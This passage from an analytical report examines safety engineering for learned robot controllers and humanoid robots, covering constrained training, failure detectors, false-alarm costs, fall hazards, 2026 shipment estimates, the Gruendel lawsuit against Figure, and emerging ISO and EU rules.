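A company can also train the policy to avoid unsafe movements. A simple method subtracts a fixed penalty for each unsafe movement from the reward for finishing a task, but the right penalty is hard to choose. If it is too small, the robot still moves unsafely to finish the task, and if it is too large, the robot may do very little.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, set a budget instead. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_r among those whose expected cost of violations J_c stays within a limit b:

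maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ b

During training, the weight on violations, such as collisions, rises while the robot's violation total exceeds a set limit and falls when the total is well below it. Some violations, such as touching dangerous equipment, add 1 to the total for every time step in which they occur. Others, such as disturbing fragile objects, are judged over a sequence of movements and add 1 only at the end of it. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the total for FLaRe, a similar training method that rewards only task success, and compared the two methods in simulated homes.

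| Task | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The safety cost fell by 84% overall, and the robot succeeded at least as often. It also failed more safely. When Zhang and colleagues gave it tasks it could almost never complete, its cost averaged 2.2 per attempt, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained with FLaRe, which kept bumping into things.

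The combined task is the closest to warehouse work, and its average of 8.1 violations per attempt is far too high for a safety case. At 60 boxes an hour, that would mean nearly 500 violations an hour. Many of these may be slight bumps, but the training method doesn't rule out serious ones, because it limits the average and many clean attempts can offset one terrible one. Changing the colours in the scenes raised the average to about 15. Zhang and colleagues ran the trained policy on a real robot for a pick-up task, but the measurements come from simulation.

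*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this kind of training for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious. Its method estimates the range of situations the robot can still escape from. The robot pursues its task while it is well inside that range and concentrates on recovery near the edge. On average across five benchmarks, its score for safety violations was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. That is a large improvement, but the violation score is still 43% of SafeVLA's.

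Training therefore can't replace the protective layer, but it makes the policy propose fewer unsafe movements, so the monitor interrupts the work less often.

### Detecting failure before the box falls

A barrier function can keep the gripper off the rack, but it doesn't detect when a box is slipping. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for such failures. A second, much smaller network, trained on the robot's successful and failed attempts, turns the numbers inside the policy's own network into a failure score. The robot stops or asks for help when the score passes a threshold. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

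The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The company chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 10%, and the method sets the threshold so that at most 10% of successful attempts trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold.

In a test on a real robot arm, researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of the training. They measured how often each method scored a random failure above a random success, where guessing would give 50%. SAFE reached 86.8% on familiar tasks but only 64.2% on new ones, slightly better than the best alternative at 60.3%. False alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five combinations of policy and test setting.

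Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the detector under tougher conditions, with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. They also trained and calibrated an improved version on scenes and instructions they had altered. The table shows the results on a real robot arm with two policies, averaged over a wide range of thresholds.

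| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Improved version | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Always predicting failure does well here because roughly 60% of the attempts failed. That rule would be useless in a warehouse where nearly every attempt succeeds, so the detectors face a harder comparison here. Even so, the original detector became much less useful when conditions changed, which is when a company would most need it. The improved version beat the rule with only one of the two policies.

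A general vision-language model could monitor a robot for danger instead, without being trained on that robot. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three such models on 25 recordings of mobile robots indoors and in crowds. Each model had to label 34,912 moments as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

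The best accuracy was 73%, but always answering "safe" would have scored 72%. No version of any model recognised more than about 1% of the unsafe moments. Farooq and colleagues then tested whether a "potentially unsafe" label came in time to prevent trouble, which is more useful to know. They counted a warning as usable if it left enough time to react and brake with a margin, but came no more than five seconds earlier than necessary. The version with the most usable warnings had these results on 86 unsafe events.

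| Outcome | Events |
|---|---|
| Usable warning | 19 |
| Too early | 49 |
| Too late | 11 |
| No warning | 7 |

A robot that stopped at every warning would have avoided many of these events, but it would often have stopped long before it needed to. Because the test starts from real events, it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for uneventful driving. The models were also small by current standards and weren't trained for this task, so a larger one might do much better if it could respond quickly enough.

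A learned detector is worth having on the warehouse robot as an extra precaution, but the safety case shouldn't depend on it for any hazard that could cause a serious injury. A shelf under the gripper to catch a slipping box would support the case better, because engineers can load it with 15 kg and check that it holds.

### Starting small and expanding

Restricting the operating domain makes the remaining claims easier to support. The company could start in aisles closed to people, with sealed boxes of a few known sizes. Boxes might still fall, but not on people, and each fall would help the company estimate the risk.

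Suppose the company wants to show that the robots drop fewer than one box every 10,000 hours before it lets people in. The zero-failure test requires about 30,000 hours without a drop. Twenty robots working 16 hours a day would reach that total in 94 days. The company could then admit trained staff, with the robots limited to 0.5 m/s, and later raise the speed or add new kinds of box. If it changes one thing at a time, it can tell which change caused a new problem.

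A new version of the policy would invalidate much of the evidence about dropped boxes, but not the analysis of the scanner and brakes. The company would therefore normally have to use the same version for all 94 days.

Because each expansion also brings in revenue, managers should write down the criterion for expanding before the test and let someone without a sales target make the decision. This would make a relaxed standard easier to spot, though it would not improve the evidence.

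### Work that requires contact

The separation rule keeps the robot from handing a box to a worker, which may be one of the jobs the customer wanted it for. Mobile robots in warehouses have mostly stayed safe by avoiding contact. Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, said at a trade show that "if your safety principle is never touch anything", it becomes very hard to touch things (Tech Briefs, 2025).

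The monitor raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It has to let the gripper touch the box but not a hand resting on the box, so some part of the system has to tell the hand from the box. If a learned model does this, the safety case again depends on a learned model.

Limiting the gripping force, as the contact rules for fence-free robots do, helps only with light boxes. To hold 15 kg between two flat pads with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the gripper must press with about 147 newtons on each side. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons when a robot may trap someone's hand, and a real gripper would need extra force to hold the box while moving. A simple solution is a transfer table, where the worker puts the box down and walks away before the robot fetches it. This preserves the separation distance but is slower than a direct handover.

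### Hazards outside the monitor's rules

A monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has defined for it. Suppose the warehouse starts to stock medicines and the robot puts the wrong medicine in a hospital's order. The robot moves slowly, keeps its distance and grips gently, so every claim about movement remains true even though a patient may be in danger. A robot could also spill hot soup on someone without exceeding any limit on force.

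Engineers can add a rule for each of these once they have thought of it. A barcode scanner can compare the medicine with the order, and a barrier function can limit how far the robot tilts an open container. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that used barrier functions to enforce constraints based on what objects are.

A separate vision-language model could look for hazards that no rule covers. Such models recognised most of the dangerous scenes in the HazardArena study, so they could catch some of the policy's mistakes. But a model's failure to find a hazard is poor evidence that none remains, because the model and the policy may have learned from similar images and text and could miss the same things.

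Warehouse staff have a better option because they control what goes on the shelves. They can refuse medicines, hot liquids and anything else whose contents matter. A family can't restrict its kitchen in the same way, so a protective layer supports a much stronger safety case in a warehouse than in a home.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the robot handles 60 boxes an hour and the failure detector gives a false alarm on 5% of them. That is three stops an hour. If a worker needs two minutes to check the robot each time, the company loses 10% of its output.

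Most checks prompted by the robot's drop detector would find nothing wrong. If the robot would drop one box in 1,000, and the detector catches 80% of drops but also raises a false alarm on about 5% of the other boxes, only about one alarm in 63 is real. Workers may soon start pressing "restart" without looking, and then even a correct alarm does little good.

Raising the threshold until only 1% of boxes cause a false alarm would recover most of the lost output, but the detector would miss more drops. This can be sensible if tests show that the missed drops are harmless. A company may also do it only because a customer complained about the stops. Uber suppressed hard braking partly to avoid false alarms, and then relied on a safety driver who wasn't watching the road.

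Shortening the separation distance is more dangerous. In a narrow aisle, a 2-metre rule stops the robot whenever anyone walks past, so a manager might want to cut the distance to 1.5 metres. That would be safe only if the robot slowed to about 0.7 m/s, which would also reduce output. If the manager cut the distance but left the speed at 1 m/s, the robot could still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when it reached a person walking towards it.

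A company can guard against this by treating these settings as part of the safety case. Only someone independent of production should be able to change them, and the robot should log every change and every override. A sudden rise in logged overrides after an update suggests that the new policy is worse, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of these protections depend on the robot being able to stop safely. The warehouse robot can, because it stands on a wide base and its brakes hold the wheels and arm still without power. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may make it fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect. Wise said in 2025 that humanoid robots didn't even have the basic red button that stops a robot, according to Tech Briefs.

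A falling robot can be roughly modelled as a rigid rod that pivots at its feet. If its height is L, its head reaches the floor at a speed of √(3gL). For a height of 1.7 metres this is about 7 m/s, roughly 13 times the limit of 0.54 m/s in the earlier example of a robot bumping into someone's chest. A real robot's joints would absorb some of the energy. To stay clear of the fall, people would have to keep at least another 1.7 metres away, increasing the separation distance from 2 metres to 3.7.

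The robot could instead crouch or sit down before it cuts the power. This is a good response when a person walks too close and the robot is working normally. But people also press an emergency stop because the software is malfunctioning, and a controlled crouch needs the balancing software to work at that moment. The engineers at Siemens had no failure rate for that software.

A company that wants a legged robot can keep people outside the area where the robot might fall, or make the robot light enough that a fall does little damage. If the job is moving boxes across a flat floor, the company can instead put the same arms on a wheeled base, so the robot stays upright when the power is cut.

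## Humanoid robots: investment, early sales and unfinished standards

Companies are selling humanoid robots by the thousand, including many that fall over if their power fails. A humanoid has two arms and a torso in roughly human proportions. Most walk on two legs, but market researchers also count some that roll on wheels. Investors value several of the makers as if these robots will soon be common in factories and homes. Most are still used for other purposes, and the main safety standard for robots that must balance to stay upright is still a draft.

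### Shipments in the first half of 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collects three conflicting estimates. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a fourth, and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest.

| Who counted | Robots shipped | Coverage |
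|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 | China |

The two highest figures come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers and may define humanoids more broadly. Counts differ even for the market leader, AgiBot, which IDC credits with about 8,600 robots and Counterpoint with about 9,700. The estimates all show that sales are growing very fast and that China dominates. IDC's total is more than five times that of a year earlier, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts Chinese makers' share of global shipments above 97%.

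Counterpoint also estimated what buyers use the robots for (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). The right-hand column shows how many robots each percentage represents out of 22,000.

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | More than 60% | More than 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
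| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Fewer than one in five of the robots went to factories and warehouses. Some customers are buying robots mainly to record training data for other robots, typically by having people guide a robot through a task over and over. The robots used for entertainment include AgiBot's small Lingxi models, which Chinese event companies rent for shows.

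AgiBot has robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and the battery maker CATL approved a line using Galbot's robots in March 2026. The Committee of 100's report says the industry has moved beyond small trials to routine use at scale. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same shipment figure, describes robots working on "trial factory lines". Counterpoint expected more pilots to turn into larger deployments in the second half of the year, which implies that many were still pilots in the summer.

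### Fences and remote operators

These counts classify robots by use. They don't show how many robots work behind a barrier or how many are controlled by a person in another room, although both figures matter more for safety than the number shipped.

Agility Robotics, an American company, keeps its humanoid Digit in a work cell with a barrier that keeps people out. In November 2025 it announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The robots had started there in mid-2024, so this was about 200 totes a day. The barrier makes it much easier for Agility to show that Digit is safe, because it can rely on the same kind of door switch as a fenced factory arm. But the barrier also removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid, which is that it can work in spaces built for people, so Agility has a commercial reason to take the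 barrier away.

Figure AI, a Californian company, tested its Figure 02 robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It said in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the zero-failure test would show only that such failures happen less often than about once in 400 hours. Earlier that year, in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, Del Rey (2025) had questioned whether Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, was exaggerating the company's work with BMW.

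Fencing a robot off from people is impractical in a home. 1X, another Californian company, began taking orders for a home robot called NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can let a 1X employee operate it remotely through its cameras. Joanna Stern, who tried the robot for the Wall Street Journal, found that a person was controlling everything it did for her.

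A remote operator resembles a safety driver, but has a narrower view and depends on the internet connection. Remote operation also produces little evidence about the robot's own software. If an employee operating a robot remotely loads a dishwasher safely a thousand times, this shows that the employee and the hardware can do the task together. Similarly, Tesla owners' supervised miles measure the driver and the software together.

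1X tries to limit the harm by making its NEO robot soft and light, at about 30 kg. Modelled as a uniform rod, a 30 kg robot 1.7 metres tall releases about 250 joules when it topples, as much as a 15 kg box dropped from that height. A robot of the same height weighing 70 kg, about as much as Figure 02, releases more than twice that energy. The lighter robot could still badly hurt a small child, but the energy of its fall is lower whether or not its software works.

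Figure is trying to make its robots work in homes without remote help. In September 2026 it reported that they had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole job. This is impressive progress for a learned policy in an unfamiliar house, but a robot that did ten such chores a day would still fail at four or five of them, and the success rate doesn't show how many of those failures would be dangerous.

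### Valuations and sales targets

Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, 15 times its value in early 2024. According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025), Figure's stated goal was to ship more than 100,000 robots in four years. If it sold 100,000 of them at the price of 1X's NEO, its revenue would be $2 billion, about a twentieth of the valuation. Figure may charge more than 1X or earn money from subscriptions, but investors are clearly counting on a market far larger than today's. The valuation was still $39 billion in December 2026, when Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that Adcock was promising robots that could work for hours in unfamiliar homes.

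Several other companies have targets that leave little room for delay. UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so it needed to deliver at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second. AgiBot wants annual revenue of more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) by 2027. Elon Musk's pay plan at Tesla includes a target of a million robots.

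Unitree, the second-largest maker, is under a different kind of pressure. It listed its shares in Shanghai after a run of profits, and its best-selling model is popular with universities and laboratories. It can make money from researchers, so it doesn't need to put robots beside assembly workers to survive the year. However, as a listed company it also has to keep growing, and research is a much smaller market than manufacturing or housework.

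Competition adds to the pressure to deploy quickly. China's main economic planning agency warned in November 2025 that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products. Buyers can compare these companies' prices and delivery dates much more easily than how often their robots fail dangerously.

Humanoid makers therefore have strong reasons to deploy quickly, but this evidence doesn't show that any of them cut a particular safety measure as a result. The most detailed claim that one did comes from a lawsuit against Figure.

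### Gruendel's allegations against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, joined Figure in October 2024 as its head of product safety. Figure dismissed him on September 2, 2025. He sued in federal court in northern California on November 21, alleging that executives rejected several of his safety proposals because they wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

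Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. The account below is Gruendel's, as reported from his complaint.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes at length from Gruendel's complaint, which alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. He says Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Without written requirements, engineers have nothing definite to test a robot against, so this allegation would matter even if nobody had nearly been hurt.

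In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard a Figure 02 could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

A rough calculation suggests that the allegation isn't physically absurd. Laboratory studies suggest that about 2,000 newtons can fracture the side of an adult skull, so the claim implies a blow of at least 4,000 newtons. That is twenty times a pain threshold of 200 newtons, which is within the range of the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066. The formula for robots without fences, v = F/√(μk), gives the speed needed for such a blow. ISO/TS 15066 gives the head a mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's hand and forearm act like a mass of 3 kg, the combined mass μ is 1.8 kg, and a force of 4,000 newtons requires a speed of nearly 8 metres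 per second, about that of a boxer's punch. However, the formula is unreliable at forces that break bone.

Almost any large factory robot could fracture a skull, so safety depends on reliably preventing the arm from moving with that much force near a person. Gruendel alleges that Figure's employees stood close to the robots without barriers, proper training or a dependable emergency stop. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door and narrowly missing an employee beside it. If the incident happened, the door, the robot's logs and the employee's account could help confirm it.

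The allegations about investors are the most directly relevant to commercial pressure. According to the complaint, prospective investors saw a detailed safety plan and liked it, and Figure weakened the plan after the funding round closed. Gruendel says he warned executives that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". According to Kalil, the complaint also alleges that managers blocked some safety measures because they would make the robot look less impressive to investors, that Figure stopped trying to certify its emergency stop, and that it removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

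Gruendel's claim that Figure cut the plan should be fairly easy to test. If it did, there should be two dated versions and messages about the change. The dates need care because the $39 billion valuation was announced in September, the month Figure dismissed him, but the private funding round may have closed well before then. A shorter plan also isn't necessarily worse, since Figure introduced a new robot, Figure 03, that October and may have dropped some work on the old model as a result. Gruendel's impact test was on the old model, so it doesn't show how hard the current robot can hit.

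The evidence about Gruendel's dismissal is mixed. He says in his complaint that Figure praised his work and gave him a $10,000 raise the day after the impact test. He also says the company attributed his dismissal to a change in business direction, which is not the reason its spokesperson later gave. Both points help him if he can document them, but his managers' opinion of his work could have changed between July and August. In June 2025 Gruendel had publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", although he was writing about the robot's battery, not its movement.

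A verdict may not settle whether the robots were dangerous. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that Gruendel is suing over retaliation and wrongful dismissal. One of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Another protects an employee who reasonably believed, even if mistakenly, that the company was breaking the law. He could therefore win without proving that a robot nearly hurt anyone. The court could also find for Figure without deciding whether the robots were safe, if the company had another good reason to dismiss him.

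There appears to be no public report of a trial, a settlement or a ruling on the truth of the allegations. In December 2026 Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the lawsuit among the controversies surrounding Adcock. For now the case consists of detailed testimony from an insider in a dispute with his former employer. If the court sees the messages and the two plans, it could have documentary evidence on part of his testimony.

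### Accidents and near misses

Most of the other published evidence about humanoid accidents is video. In February 2025, a Unitree H1 performing at a festival in China lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. It may simply have stumbled. In another video that year, an H1 hanging from a frame thrashed its arms and legs and pulled the frame over while people nearby backed away. Its owner explained that his team had run the robot's balancing software while its feet were off the ground.

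That explanation is plausible for a learned controller, which keeps correcting the robot's posture until the sensors show that the robot is balanced. If the feet touch nothing, the corrections don't have the expected effect, and the controller may make larger ones. A simple check that the feet are carrying weight before the controller starts would prevent this, but developers have to anticipate the problem to include one.

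Videos are a poor way to estimate risk because people share the most dramatic ones and companies have no reason to publish footage from their own laboratories. Incident databases that depend on news reports don't solve the problem. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary and is based on Gruendel's claims. A count of such entries would include an allegation that Figure denies.

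The legal duties to report incidents are much narrower for humanoid robots than for driverless cars. American employers must tell OSHA within eight hours if a worker dies and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital or loses an eye or a limb. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Neither rule would normally cover a robot that punched a refrigerator in its maker's laboratory. The operator of a driverless car that put a similar dent in a parked van would usually have to include the crash in a monthly report to NHTSA.

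Even a complete list of injuries wouldn't give an injury rate, because nobody publishes how many hours humanoids work near people. Shipment estimates differ by a factor of two, and they count a robot in storage the same as one on a busy factory floor. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore only weak evidence that humanoids are safe.

### What the rules ask of a learned controller

Several new rules for robots are on the way, but few of them applied in early December 2026.

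| Rule | What it asks of a learned controller | Binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Safe behaviour in a balancing robot at an industrial site | No, still a draft |
| ISO 13482 | Wrong decisions must not create an unacceptable risk | No, voluntary |
| China's 2026 standards framework | Future standards for intelligence, safety and ethics | No, mostly a plan |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An outside assessment if certain learned systems perform a safety function | From January 20, 2027 |
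| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, records and human oversight | No, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing in advance, but compensation for harm from defects | For products sold after December 9, 2026 |

ISO 25785-1 matters most for humanoids in factories. Existing standards for industrial robots, including ISO 10218, don't cover the risk of a robot losing its balance. According to the proposal sent to ISO members, balancing robots were already in use, and no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. The project reached a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft by June 2026. National bodies still have to vote on a later draft before publication. DIN, Germany's standards body, began work on adopting the standard in March 2026 (*Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled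 stability*), so it may become a European standard too.

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* leaves large gaps. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which leaves out shops, festivals and homes. It also excludes a robot when a person alone controls its speed and direction of travel, for instance by remote control. As with ISO 10218, the first part covers only the robot, and a separate part will cover how companies install and use it.

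The main standard for robots in homes and public places is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more generally. It requires the maker to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. This suits a learned controller because it doesn't assume that anyone can predict each movement, but the maker still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a home robot run by a generalist policy, limits on weight and force are much easier to defend than a claim that its decisions are reliable.

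In early 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoids, covering areas such as computing, components, complete machines, and safety and ethics. The framework mostly sets out what China intends to standardise, so it doesn't give makers a failure rate to meet. Most Chinese standards are voluntary, though a city or a state-owned company can require them when it buys robots. Nearly all of the world's humanoids come from China, so the standards its committees eventually write could influence robots sold everywhere.

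The EU's Machinery Regulation will be the most demanding of the binding rules. It replaces a directive under which makers could certify most robots themselves. From January 20, 2027, an outside body must assess any system that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. For example, if a neural network controls when a robot stops for a person, the maker may no longer be able to certify it alone.

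A maker can avoid the outside assessment by using a conventional scanner and controller for the safety function and the learned policy only for the robot's work. This easier legal route is also good engineering, since it matches the design of the warehouse robot described earlier. The wording is less clear for a network that learns during development but stays fixed after sale, because makers could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves.

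The regulation also bars such machinery from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". A company can define both for a robot that moves boxes in two aisles, but the task is hard to define for a home robot whose selling point is that it will attempt any chore. Regulators could accept "household chores", which would make the requirement almost meaningless, or insist on a list of chores, which would limit what the company can sell.

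The AI Act adds less for now because an amendment postponed its duties for makers of high-risk systems, who will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties now start on December 2, 2027 for some uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators also argued over whether AI in machinery should follow the Act directly or only the machinery rules, so the details for robots may change again.

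The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and hold the maker responsible for defects that appear later through updates or learning under its control. They don't specify how a product must be built. A court can presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be very difficult. This matters for neural networks because nobody may be able to identify the faulty part. In the launch model, the rules increase the share of the harm that the company bears, though some countries may be late in writing them into national law.

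The United States has no comparable law for humanoids. OSHA can apply its general workplace rules, and the consumer product regulator can order a recall, but neither approves robots before they go on sale.

### The companies' reasons for deploying now

Humanoid makers argue that robots need experience in real places because no laboratory can reproduce every kitchen or loading bay. Figure's home trials offer some support, as they suggest that varied data helps a great deal. The full version of its model completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without a large dataset of human behaviour. But because that dataset was about people, the improvement is not evidence that a company has to put robots in customers' homes. It could record people doing chores, or pay for supervised trials in borrowed houses, before selling any robots.

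Real use can still reveal faults that recordings don't, such as a hand that overheats after six hours. Companies can find many of these faults in small pilots in closed cells. Those pilots are the strongest part of their case for early deployment, but the case weakens as the pilots grow. UBTech aims to produce 5,000 robots a year, far more than anyone needs to find such faults.

Figure and others also say humanoids will relieve labour shortages. They may help warehouses that can't fill night shifts and families who can't find or afford a carer. But according to Counterpoint, less than a fifth of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to manufacturing and logistics, and most of the rest went to entertainment and research. A labour shortage makes a working robot more valuable, but no safer. If a robot succeeds at barely half its chores, someone has to stay nearby to finish the rest, which uses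 up some of the labour it was supposed to save.

Driverless-car companies made similar arguments about experience, and most of them started with a trained employee in the driver's seat. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 6 million miles around Phoenix with a person on board come to 300,000 hours, or 240 times what Figure reported from BMW. This comparison favors Waymo because a car on a public road needs far more evidence than a robot behind a barrier, but it becomes fairer once a humanoid works outside the barrier.

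Running a robot inside a work cell, as Agility does, is more cautious than anything Uber or Cruise did, because the cell keeps bystanders away. Relying on a remote operator for a home robot is less cautious than putting a good safety driver in a test car. The operator may be able to stop the robot's arm but can't catch the robot when it falls. Remote help can also come too late, as it did when Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian.

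Another difference is that Waymo and Cruise owned and ran their fleets, so each could take every car off the road in a day, while humanoid makers mostly sell their robots. If the customer keeps a robot connected to the internet, the maker can update its software or disable it remotely, but can't easily tell who is standing next to it or whether the customer has moved it out of its cell because the fence was in the way.
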